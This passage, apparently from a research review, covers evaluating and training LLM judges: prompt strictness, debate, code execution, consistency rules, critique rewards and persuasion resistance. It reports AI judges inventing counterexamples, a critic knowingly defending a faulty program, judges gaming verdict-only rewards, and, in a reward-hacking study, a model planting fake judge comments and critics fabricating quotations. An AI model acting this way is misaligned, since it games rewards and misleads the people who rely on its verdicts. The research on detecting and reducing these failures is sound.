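A standard of proof specifies what the judge must show before giving a verdict. In the programming experiments, the judge could reject a program only if it found a specific input and traced the code to a wrong output. Arguing that the code looked fragile was not enough. To accept a program, the judge had to confirm the correct output on at least one non-trivial example.

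These requirements are less balanced than they look, because one correct output is weak evidence that a program works. A judge that tested the largest-number program only on 3, 9, 4 could meet the standard for acceptance and still approve the program with its bug. The instructions also told the judge to pick an example from the problem statement, which the proposer had probably tried already. A better instruction would require a boundary case that neither party has used.

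The same prompt told judges not to reject programs over contrived corner cases. This protects good programs from silly objections, but a judge might also dismiss the input 0 in Blocked Points, or a list of negative numbers, as contrived. A clearer rule is that a wrong output counts against the program if the task permits the input.

Some answers meet neither standard. The programming prompt instructed the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, which is risky when verdicts are used as rewards. The puzzle prompt was much stricter about acceptance, requiring the judge to derive the rule from the examples, check the grid against it, and reject the answer if it confirmed a single mismatch.

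Allowing an "undecided" verdict would save the judge from guessing, but judges can overuse it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave ten judges the same evidence on 293 claims. Annotators had marked 215 of the claims as supported or refuted, but between 17 and 82 of these ended as "not enough information", depending on the judge. The researchers did not confirm that the evidence was sufficient in every case, so some of these verdicts may have been reasonable.

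### What happened when a simpler prompt replaced the strict one

Elasky and colleagues noticed that the judge on the large Qwen pair sometimes rejected programs that both the proposer and the critic had called correct, citing counterexamples it had made up. They suspected the prompt and removed four instructions at once:

- Trace at least one example through the code before giving a verdict.
- Treat the proposer's defence of its own code as biased.
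- Find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program.
- Lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

The list doesn't include a separate instruction to verify the program independently, so even the simpler prompt probably asked for some checking. The researchers then had the judges evaluate the same answers and speeches again. The table gives macro-F1.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B, strict | Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | gpt-oss-20B, strict | gpt-oss-20B, simpler |
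|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.723 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.769 | 0.707 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.787 | 0.732 |

The simpler prompt raised the Qwen judge's scores without a critic by about 8 points and hardly changed its other scores, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. About half of the original advantage came from the original prompt making the judge worse at consultancy. When the larger Qwen3.5-122B was the judge, no score changed by more than 1.5 points, and debate's advantage fell from 3.3 points to 1.9, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

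Elasky and colleagues suggest that the strict prompt led the smaller Qwen judge to overrule right answers when it had heard only one side. Their error counts show that this can't be the whole explanation. When that judge saw only the answer, eliminating every false negative would have raised macro-F1 only to about 0.71, but the simpler prompt reached 0.746, so it must have reduced false positives too. The instruction to lean towards "correct" is an obvious possible cause, but the experiment can't show which of the four was responsible.

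The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in every format, although the drop in consultancy could be chance. Malformed output explains at least part of the loss. In debate, the share of verdicts that software could read fell from over 99% to 87%, apparently because the longer instructions had also helped the model keep to the required output format. If the unreadable verdicts were spread evenly and counted as misses, they alone would lower macro-F1 in debate from 0.787 to about 0.73, which is the entire drop, so the simpler prompt may not have harmed this judge's reasoning in debate at all. A builder who enforces the output format separately could change the instructions about checking without this side effect.

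Longer instructions don't reliably help strong judges either. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with two prompts on finding faulty steps in mathematical solutions. It scored 85.3 with the short prompt and 83.9 with the more elaborate one, a difference well within the margin of error. The elaborate prompt also asked for the severity of each error and evidence for it, which the score didn't measure.

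### A real counterexample and an invented one

Two debates on the large Qwen pair show what a judge may do when it is told to press for a failing input. In "Two Teams", the program kept the players in a linked list, where each player's entry records the neighbours on either side and −1 meant no left neighbour. The judge said the program would use −1 as a position in an array. In Python, that would overwrite the last entry.

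The line just above the one the judge cited prevents this by checking for −1 first. The judge then traced one of the problem's examples twice and got two different outputs, 1121212 and 1111122. The program prints 1121122, the expected output. The judge had overruled a proposer and a critic that were both right.

In "Construct a tree", the judge also overruled both parties, but this time its counterexample did make the program fail. In their summary, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but in the full transcript the critic endorsed the program. In its reasoning before a speech, the critic worked out the bound and saw that the program would accept impossible inputs. It still argued that the program was correct, citing an instruction not to change its position. The judge may have been able to read the critic's reasoning from before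 the speech.

A critic's instructions should therefore let it withdraw an endorsement when it finds a fault. The judge's instructions have a different weakness. Both of the judge's rejections named a specific fault and showed a trace, so a reader could not tell them apart by style. Requiring a failing input protects good programs from rejection only if a person or software runs the program on that input.

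In debate, this judge accepted wrong programs more than twice as often as it rejected correct ones, so invented bugs were not its main problem. Removing the strict instructions raised its debate score by only 1.4 points, which could be noise.

### Comparing accounts of the task

A judge can do a lot of work and still test the wrong thing if it checks an answer against the proposer's account of the task instead of the task itself. Elasky and colleagues found this error, called frame inheritance, in 89% to 100% of the judges' false positives on visual puzzles.

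For one puzzle, the proposer predicted a 20-by-20 grid made of four copies or reflections of the 10-by-10 input. In consultancy, the judge confirmed that the grid fitted this description and endorsed the grid. One of the puzzle's worked examples, also with a 10-by-10 input, contradicts the description, but the judge never checked the description against that example. The predicted grid was wrong in 165 of its 400 cells.

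In the debate about the same puzzle, the critic considered objecting that the input appeared twice in the predicted grid, but dropped the point and agreed with the proposer. The judge took up the objection, checked it against all five worked examples and rejected the grid.

Elasky and colleagues suggest building this comparison into the prompt, though they did not test it. Before giving a verdict, the judge would compare the proposer's and critic's accounts of the task and name the check that best distinguishes them. This can't help when both parties misread the problem in the same way, as they did with the candy problem, so the judge should also write its own account from the task text alone.

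### Running code and looking things up

A judge that only reads text can't see whether a program runs or whether an agent really changed a file. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent-as-a-judge" for judges that gather such evidence, make targeted checks, or reassess a judgment using what another check found. The term doesn't cover asking the same judge for several overall scores or giving copies of it different personas.

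Running code can do much of a judge's work more cheaply. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 contest problems. Each model then read its three programs and chose one, and it could run the problem's published examples. The researchers compared these choices with picking the program that passed the most published examples.

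| How the final program was chosen | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| By the model as judge | 376 |
| By the judge, or the first available program if it made no usable choice | 437 |
| By published examples passed | 453 |

At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 cases, so selecting programs with the published examples found nearly every correct one available. The judge fell short mostly because it returned no usable choice in 61 cases, which a simple fallback recovered at no extra cost. Using the judge only to break ties gave 452 correct programs, no improvement over the examples alone. Dropping the judge also reduced model costs by 12% to 49%.

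In this experiment, the judge chose among three programs, which is easier than deciding whether one program is correct. If all three are wrong, the one that passes the most examples is still wrong. The published examples may also omit the boundary cases that the proposer missed.

Software checks are sometimes wrong too. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 of Yang and colleagues' 100 contest problems at first, and 99 after the researchers supplied a missing library. Elasky and colleagues found a benchmark test that every correct program failed because it required three files with the same name, which would overwrite one another. When they repaired the benchmark, they ran each new test on a reference solution and discarded the test if that solution failed. An operator can do the same before letting a test overrule a judge.

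The benefit of looking up sources is less certain. Pavlíček and colleagues first had a small Qwen model check claims against collections that contained little besides the annotators' evidence. A single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate search procedures, including an agent that chose its own tools, used two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy.

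The model then checked the same claims against all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and more searches did not clearly recover the loss. On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all of the loss came from claims that the annotators thought the sources could not settle. In one set, the model correctly reported insufficient evidence for 24 of 34 such claims with the small collection, but for only 6 with all of Wikipedia. The small collection often held nothing on the subject, while Wikipedia supplied related pages that the model treated as decisive. A judge with a search tool should therefore have to quote the passage that settles the claim and explain how it does so.

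These results come from one small model, and a stronger judge might use its searches better. You et al. also report uneven gains when they compare five judges that gather evidence or make explicit checks. Their benchmarks mostly test agreement with preferences, where outside evidence may matter less than for programs or factual claims.

### Rules that overrule the judge

Software can also check whether a judge's reply is consistent. Pavlíček and colleagues' system replaced a verdict with "not enough information" if the reply broke a rule. One rule required the judge to have marked at least one passage as agreeing with its verdict. Another required a verdict of "conflicting evidence" if and only if the judge had marked passages on both sides. For a third rule, the system looked for words such as "said" or "announced" and used a second model call to check who had made the statement and when.

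The rules changed 24 of the 293 verdicts in the single-search runs on the small collections.

| Rule | Right verdict made wrong | Wrong verdict made right | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages must match the verdict | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflicts must be declared | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attributions need a second check | 7 | 1 | 2 |

On the 100 claims from real-world fact-checks, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. The attribution rule did the most harm, partly because it matched words regardless of their meaning. For example, it treated a claim that revenue "goes to states" as a report of what someone had stated.

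The rule about matching passages detected a real fault but corrected it badly. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge reasoned that the evidence refuted this and marked the passage as refuting it, but wrote "supported" as its verdict. The rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. In all five cases of this kind, the judge's reasoning and its marking of the passages indicated the right verdict. The system could have asked the judge to resolve the contradiction instead of abstaining.

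The same rules affect judges differently. In the comparison of ten judges, which left out the attribution rule, one judge reached four more right verdicts with the rules and another reached fifteen fewer. A builder can see how the rules affect a particular judge by recording each verdict before and after they are applied.

### Longer judging and more judges

More reasoning doesn't always improve a verdict, as GPT-4o's mixed results with false reference answers showed.

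Yang and colleagues compared a judge with majority voting on mathematics problems. Each model wrote three solutions to a problem, then read them together and chose one, with the same token limit for choosing as for writing one solution. This method, with a fallback for when the model made no choice, gave 186 correct answers in 292 cases. Majority voting gave 182 and cost 12% to 21% less. The difference of four could easily be due to chance.

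Voting did much worse when Wang and colleagues had judges identify faulty steps. They scored the panels by balanced F1, which is high only if a panel finds most of the faulty steps and accepts most of the sound ones. Majority voting scored 9 to 26 points below discussion, because judges seldom cited exactly the same step. Judges who reach the same final answer support each other, but two judges who cite different errors may both be right. Keeping every error that any judge listed preserved most of the gain from using several judges and beat discussion for two of six panels.

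Combining cheap judges can be worthwhile. Three copies of gpt-oss-120B scored 82.3 after discussion and 80.3 when another call merged their lists, while the best single copy scored about 69. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 alone. Judging 200 solutions cost $12.35 with discussion, $6.50 with merging and $79.13 with Opus. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, so the cheap panel roughly matched the best single judge. Every call used high reasoning effort, so these results don't show how much reasoning each judge needs.

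### A prompt for judging programs

A builder can combine these measures to judge programs. In a first call, a model receives only the task and writes five test inputs, including boundary cases, with their correct outputs. Software runs the proposer's program on the inputs. The judge then receives the task, the program, the results and any critique, without names or earlier scores, and it can run code.

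> 1. Using only the task text, state what the program must do. Note where the author's or the critic's account differs.
> 2. For each disputed claim, choose an input that would show who is right. Write down the output the task requires, then run the program.
> 3. Answer "incorrect" only if a run gives a wrong output on an input the task permits. Report the input and both outputs.
> 4. Answer "correct" only if the program passes an ordinary case and a boundary case that neither party used, and you can explain why the method works for all permitted inputs.
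> 5. Otherwise answer "undecided" and name the check that would settle the question.
> 6. Finding no fault is an acceptable result. The record may be incomplete, so do not treat missing text as evidence for either side.

If the first call lists −5, −2 for the largest-number program, running the program determines the verdict, regardless of what the author or the critic says. An operator should still compare this prompt with a shorter one on answers already known to be right or wrong, because the same change affected Elasky and colleagues' judges in opposite ways.

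The judge's records can show whether it is failing, and in which direction.

| Where to look | Accepts too readily | Rejects too readily |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of known correctness | Endorses many wrong ones | Rejects many right ones |
| Test inputs | Uses only examples from the task or the author | Uses inputs the task rules out |
| Written traces | Show correct outputs that the program doesn't produce | Show failures that disappear when the program runs |
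| Reasons | Restate the author's explanation | Cite faults that nearby code prevents |
| "Undecided" | Almost never appears | Appears even when a test has settled the question |

An operator can measure how often a judge invents bugs, without labelled answers, by rerunning every failing input the judge reports. If the judge reports 50 and the program gives the stated wrong output on only 30, the other 20 traces were false. Lowering the standard for rejection would let more of these through, so it is better to discard any objection that a run doesn't confirm. If the judge accepts too readily, the operator can plant known faults in correct programs and see which ones the judge's tests miss.

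## Training judges to check

Reinforcement learning changes the model behind a judge, which better instructions and tools leave unchanged. A trainer collects answers already known to be right or wrong and has the judge assess each one several times. Assessments that reach the right verdict are rewarded, which makes the judge more likely to write similar ones. The approach grew out of work that trained models to write critiques and prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

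### What a reward for the verdict teaches

A right verdict earns the same reward however the judge reached it. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a judge in training can read a critic's verdicts, which are right on 905 of 1,000 answers. Copying the critic earns an average reward of 0.905. If the judge's own checks lead to the right verdict only 85% of the time, training will favour copying. Checking earns more only on answers where the critic is wrong and a check would reveal it. To train the judge to check, a trainer needs to include plenty of those answers or leave the critic out.

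A judge can also skip checking when it has no critic to copy. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains judges to assess images, warns that a judge can earn a reward that depends only on its verdict by guessing or by following surface patterns. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, saw this happen with mathematics. When about 75% of the solutions in the training data were wrong, their judge soon called nearly every solution wrong, since that verdict was right about three times in four. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

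### Learning from filtered critiques

Yang and colleagues wanted their judges to learn whether a solution fails and why. They first trained two small mathematics models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, to solve problems, and kept the solutions the models wrote during training. Another model then compared each solution with a reference solution and wrote a step-by-step critique ending in "True" or "False", without mentioning the reference. The researchers discarded every critique whose verdict was wrong.

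The judges learned to imitate the remaining critiques, about 170,000 for the smaller judge and 116,000 for the larger. Reinforcement learning could not have started without this step, because the untrained models often just repeated the prompt when asked for a critique.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, the judge no longer saw a reference solution. It received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the quality of its critique didn't directly affect the reward. The researchers used only problems that the solver got right less than 60% of the time, so that the judge would focus more on correct answers that only a minority of solutions reach.

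In the final test, the solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the judge assessed each solution 16 times. Each solution then counted as a vote for its answer, and the vote had more weight the more often the judge had endorsed the solution.

| How the final answer was chosen | Accuracy, 1.5B models | Accuracy, 7B models |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, on average | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Majority vote | 55.7% | 61.8% |
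| Vote weighted by the judge after imitation | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Vote weighted by the judge after reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 63.0% |

The larger judge improved on a majority vote by only 1.2 points, and it used 256 critiques per problem to do so. The smaller judge was more useful, particularly when the system could decline to answer. When a right answer scored +1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0, reinforcement learning raised the smaller system's score from 20.5 to 32.7 and the larger system's from 30.2 to 31.3.

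In small samples, human reviewers found only 77% to 80% of the training critiques correct, even though the critiques' verdicts were right. The model that wrote them had also seen the reference solution. One critique simply gives 56 as the right answer to a problem about football matches, and a judge that imitates it may learn to state answers without learning to work them out. Reinforcement learning could correct this habit, because an invented answer often leads to a wrong verdict. But Yang and colleagues had reviewers rate only the training critiques, so it is unclear how often the finished judge's critiques were sound.

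### Rewarding the critique

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to read a mathematical proof, list its faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward depended on how close this score came to an expert's, so the judge could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. They then included the critique in the reward.

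To prevent this, experts rated a set of the judge's critiques, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give similar ratings. It assesses whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward was

reward = correct format × closeness of the score × quality of the critique

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score gets no reward if the meta-verifier gives the critique a zero. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so testing only the scores would not have shown any of this improvement.

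The meta-verifier also supplied the quality ratings, so the judge may partly have learned to write whatever the meta-verifier rates highly. However, there is some independent evidence that the judge was good. Shao and colleagues used it to train a model to write proofs, and human experts gave that model's best proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

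Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, so labelling new proofs also took less work. The judge analysed each proof many times, and a low score was kept only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes another proof judge trained with a meta-verifier. The system accepts a proof only if eight separate assessments all accept it, and it reached an F1 of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5's. Requiring agreement makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common. If each assessment independently missed a certain flaw half the time, all eight would miss it in 0.4% of cases. But if each independently rejected 5% of sound proofs, the system would reject 34% of them. Assessments by the same model tend to share mistakes, which weakens both effects.

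Outside mathematics, a trainer can compare the judge's reasons with those of human experts, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. In one of their examples, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, both chose the response that the experts preferred. o3 noticed that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. But o3-mini praised the chosen response for a heading that said the advertisements were under 100 characters, so it had accepted the proposer's testimony. A reward based only on the verdict would have been the same for both judges.

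Wang and colleagues trained a judge with a reward that was zero for a wrong verdict. For a right verdict, it depended on how many of the experts' reasons the judge gave and how high it ranked them. This judge reproduced 37% of the experts' reasons, compared with 25% for one trained on verdicts alone. It was also 3 points more accurate on one benchmark and 7 on another.

Naming a real fault is better evidence of checking than a correct verdict, but it isn't proof, because a judge could guess that a long advertisement breaks the character limit without counting. The method also needs experts to write down their reasons, which makes the training data more expensive.

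### Learning to run code

Checks such as counting characters are better done by software. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen3 judges to write and run code while comparing answers. A wrong verdict earned 0. A correct verdict earned 1 if the judge followed the output format, ran code no more than three times and got no errors; otherwise it earned 0.1. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, a correct verdict could earn the full reward only if the judge used no code.

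The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer from a pair, averaged over five sets of questions. The trained judges in the table learned without examples from a stronger model.

| Judge | No code | Code, without training | Code, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.8% | 78.0% | not trained |

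The small judges gained almost nothing from the tool until they learned to use it. Gemini gained 3 points without training, so a stronger judge may need less training.

In one task, a letter had to be entirely in capitals and contain the letter O at least 40 times. The untrained 8B judge counted by reading, found 23 Os in one letter and 20 in the other, and preferred the second letter for having more. The trained judge wrote a few lines of code, which counted 58 and 60 Os and showed that the second letter contained lower-case text.

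Some of the improvement came from the training rather than the tool. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained other judges on the same data without code. The judges with code were more accurate on reasoning and on following instructions, and slightly less accurate on chat and safety. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the program tests the point in dispute, so a judge could run an irrelevant program, guess the right verdict and still receive the full reward.

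### Resisting wrong arguments and accepting right ones

A judge also has to learn when to change its verdict if someone disputes it. If a trainer rewards it only for keeping its verdict, it will learn to reject good objections along with bad ones. Most research on this has tested models that answer questions, but judges face the same choice.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then argued with them for three rounds. They argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B only to resist arguments for wrong answers, and another to accept arguments for right answers as well. They also tried a prompt that told the model to be cautious and to accept correct information. The table shows how often each version changed its answer.

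| Version | Knowledge: right correction / wrong argument | Safety: right correction / wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% / 96.7% | 71.7% / 94.2% |
| Cautious prompt | 98.6% / 94.8% | 87.3% / 81.1% |
| Trained to resist | 14.4% / 6.6% | 1.2% / 0.7% |
| Balanced training | 89.4% / 73.5% | 70.3% / 14.0% |

The version trained to resist scored very well on a test of wrong arguments, but it accepted almost no corrections about safety. Balanced training worked well on safety questions, where the model accepted right corrections 56 points more often than wrong arguments. On knowledge questions the difference was only 16 points, probably because the model lacked the knowledge to tell good arguments from bad ones. Before seeing any argument, it answered about 37% of the knowledge questions correctly with or without balanced training, while its accuracy on safety questions rose from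 72% to 89% with the training.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) introduced the balanced approach in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, followed the different ways each conversation could continue, and trained models to prefer replies that led to more right answers. Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation in 61% of cases before training, 15% after training to resist, and 23% after balanced training. On a test with equal numbers of helpful and misleading challenges, balanced training raised the average accuracy of three models from 49% to 64%.

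The balanced models changed their answers when the alternative seemed likely and their own answer did not. The other speaker's apparent confidence mattered less. This is a sensible way to weigh testimony, but the models are still comparing how plausible two answers seem, and they may do that without checking either one.

Balanced training doesn't always work. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how four small open models responded to unsupported pressure and to a note containing relevant evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced how often it gave way by 33 points, but also reduced how often it corrected its mistakes from evidence by about 50 points. Training on both kinds of example helped, but it didn't improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

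Stronger models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models suggestions that contradicted their answers, half of them right and half wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from a user and 27% from a source described as reliable, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looked less sycophantic, but it also accepted far fewer suggestions from the reliable source. Prompts against sycophancy lowered adoption of suggestions from both the user and the source.

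The conflict may be partly due to how researchers test models. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that giving way to pressure and correcting mistakes rise and fall together when a model can't finish its reasoning. When models have room to reason, this link disappears, and they correct mistakes more than they give way to pressure. Someone training a judge should therefore measure both behaviours, allowing replies as long as those the judge will write in actual use.

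### A moderator that avoided taking sides

A judge can also respond to conflicting arguments by endorsing neither. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a fact-checking system in which one model defends a claim, another attacks it, and a moderator gives the verdict. Both debaters see the same evidence. The moderator can find the claim supported or refuted, or choose "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

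Without training, a moderator based on Llama-3.1-8B was right on 53.8% of claims, compared with 62.4% for the same model without a debate. The moderator often said there was not enough evidence when there was, with a false positive rate of 25.0% for that verdict. It was right on 69% of the claims it settled after one round, but on only 35% of those that took longer.

There were no debates with expert verdicts to train on, so He and colleagues made some by running their system on 3,068 claims that human fact-checkers had already labelled. The untrained moderator got 936 of them wrong. For each of these, GPT-4o received the debate and the human verdict and explained how the verdict followed from the debate. They then trained the moderator to imitate the right verdicts and their explanations, without reinforcement learning.

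| Moderator | Accuracy | False "not enough evidence" | False "conflicting evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.8% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Trained | 72.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The rise in accuracy is better evidence that training helped than the near-zero false positive rate, because a moderator that just stopped answering "not enough evidence" would also have a false positive rate near zero. The corrected mistakes contributed most, since training on them alone gave an accuracy of 70.8%, compared with 63.0% for training only on cases the moderator had already got right.

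The debate added less than the training did. A single Llama model that other researchers had trained on the same claims reached 70.2% without debating. GPT-4o also had the correct verdict before it wrote its explanations, which may have taught the moderator to justify verdicts rather than test the evidence. Human raters thought that 95% of the explanations probably reflected the debate accurately, but an explanation can do that even if the debate didn't settle the claim.

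### Debate as a training signal

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate can also improve training when the judge itself isn't trained. In their baseline run, a Gemini model learned to exploit the errors of its weaker judge. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, arguing that its solutions were wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solution's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critique's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used known answers only to measure the results.

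The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect judgment, measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily while the rewards kept rising, but it stayed stable for much longer when there was a critic.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and then declined. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and it's time to stop training.

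Without a critic, the model began adding comments to its solutions that seemed to come from the judge. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Over the run, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the model did not learn to add these comments, though it still skipped steps. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solutions, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge.

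The critic did not become more honest. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but it lost reward whenever the judge accepted one, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss, accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

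Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were least reliable with no critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when the model could also answer the critique. With this rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly as high an accuracy as training under the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal did not help.

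This is compatible with the finding that rebuttals add little at test time, because the critics in those experiments had not been trained to win. A critic in training learns whatever works on the judge. Against the weakened judge, it learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solution had misread the problem. Suppose such a bluff at first defeats 2% of correct solutions. Even a perfect rebuttal could then rescue only that 2%, but if training raises the figure to 50%, it could rescue half of all correct solutions.

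Rebuttals also affect what the model learns next. If the critic's bluffs defeat right and wrong solutions equally often, the rewards no longer favour right ones. A rebuttal should restore some of that advantage, because a model defending a right solution can point to what it actually wrote. The rebuttals in this experiment, however, also used capital letters and accusations. They probably added little for the standard judge, which worked through the mathematics step by step and could test the critic's objections itself.
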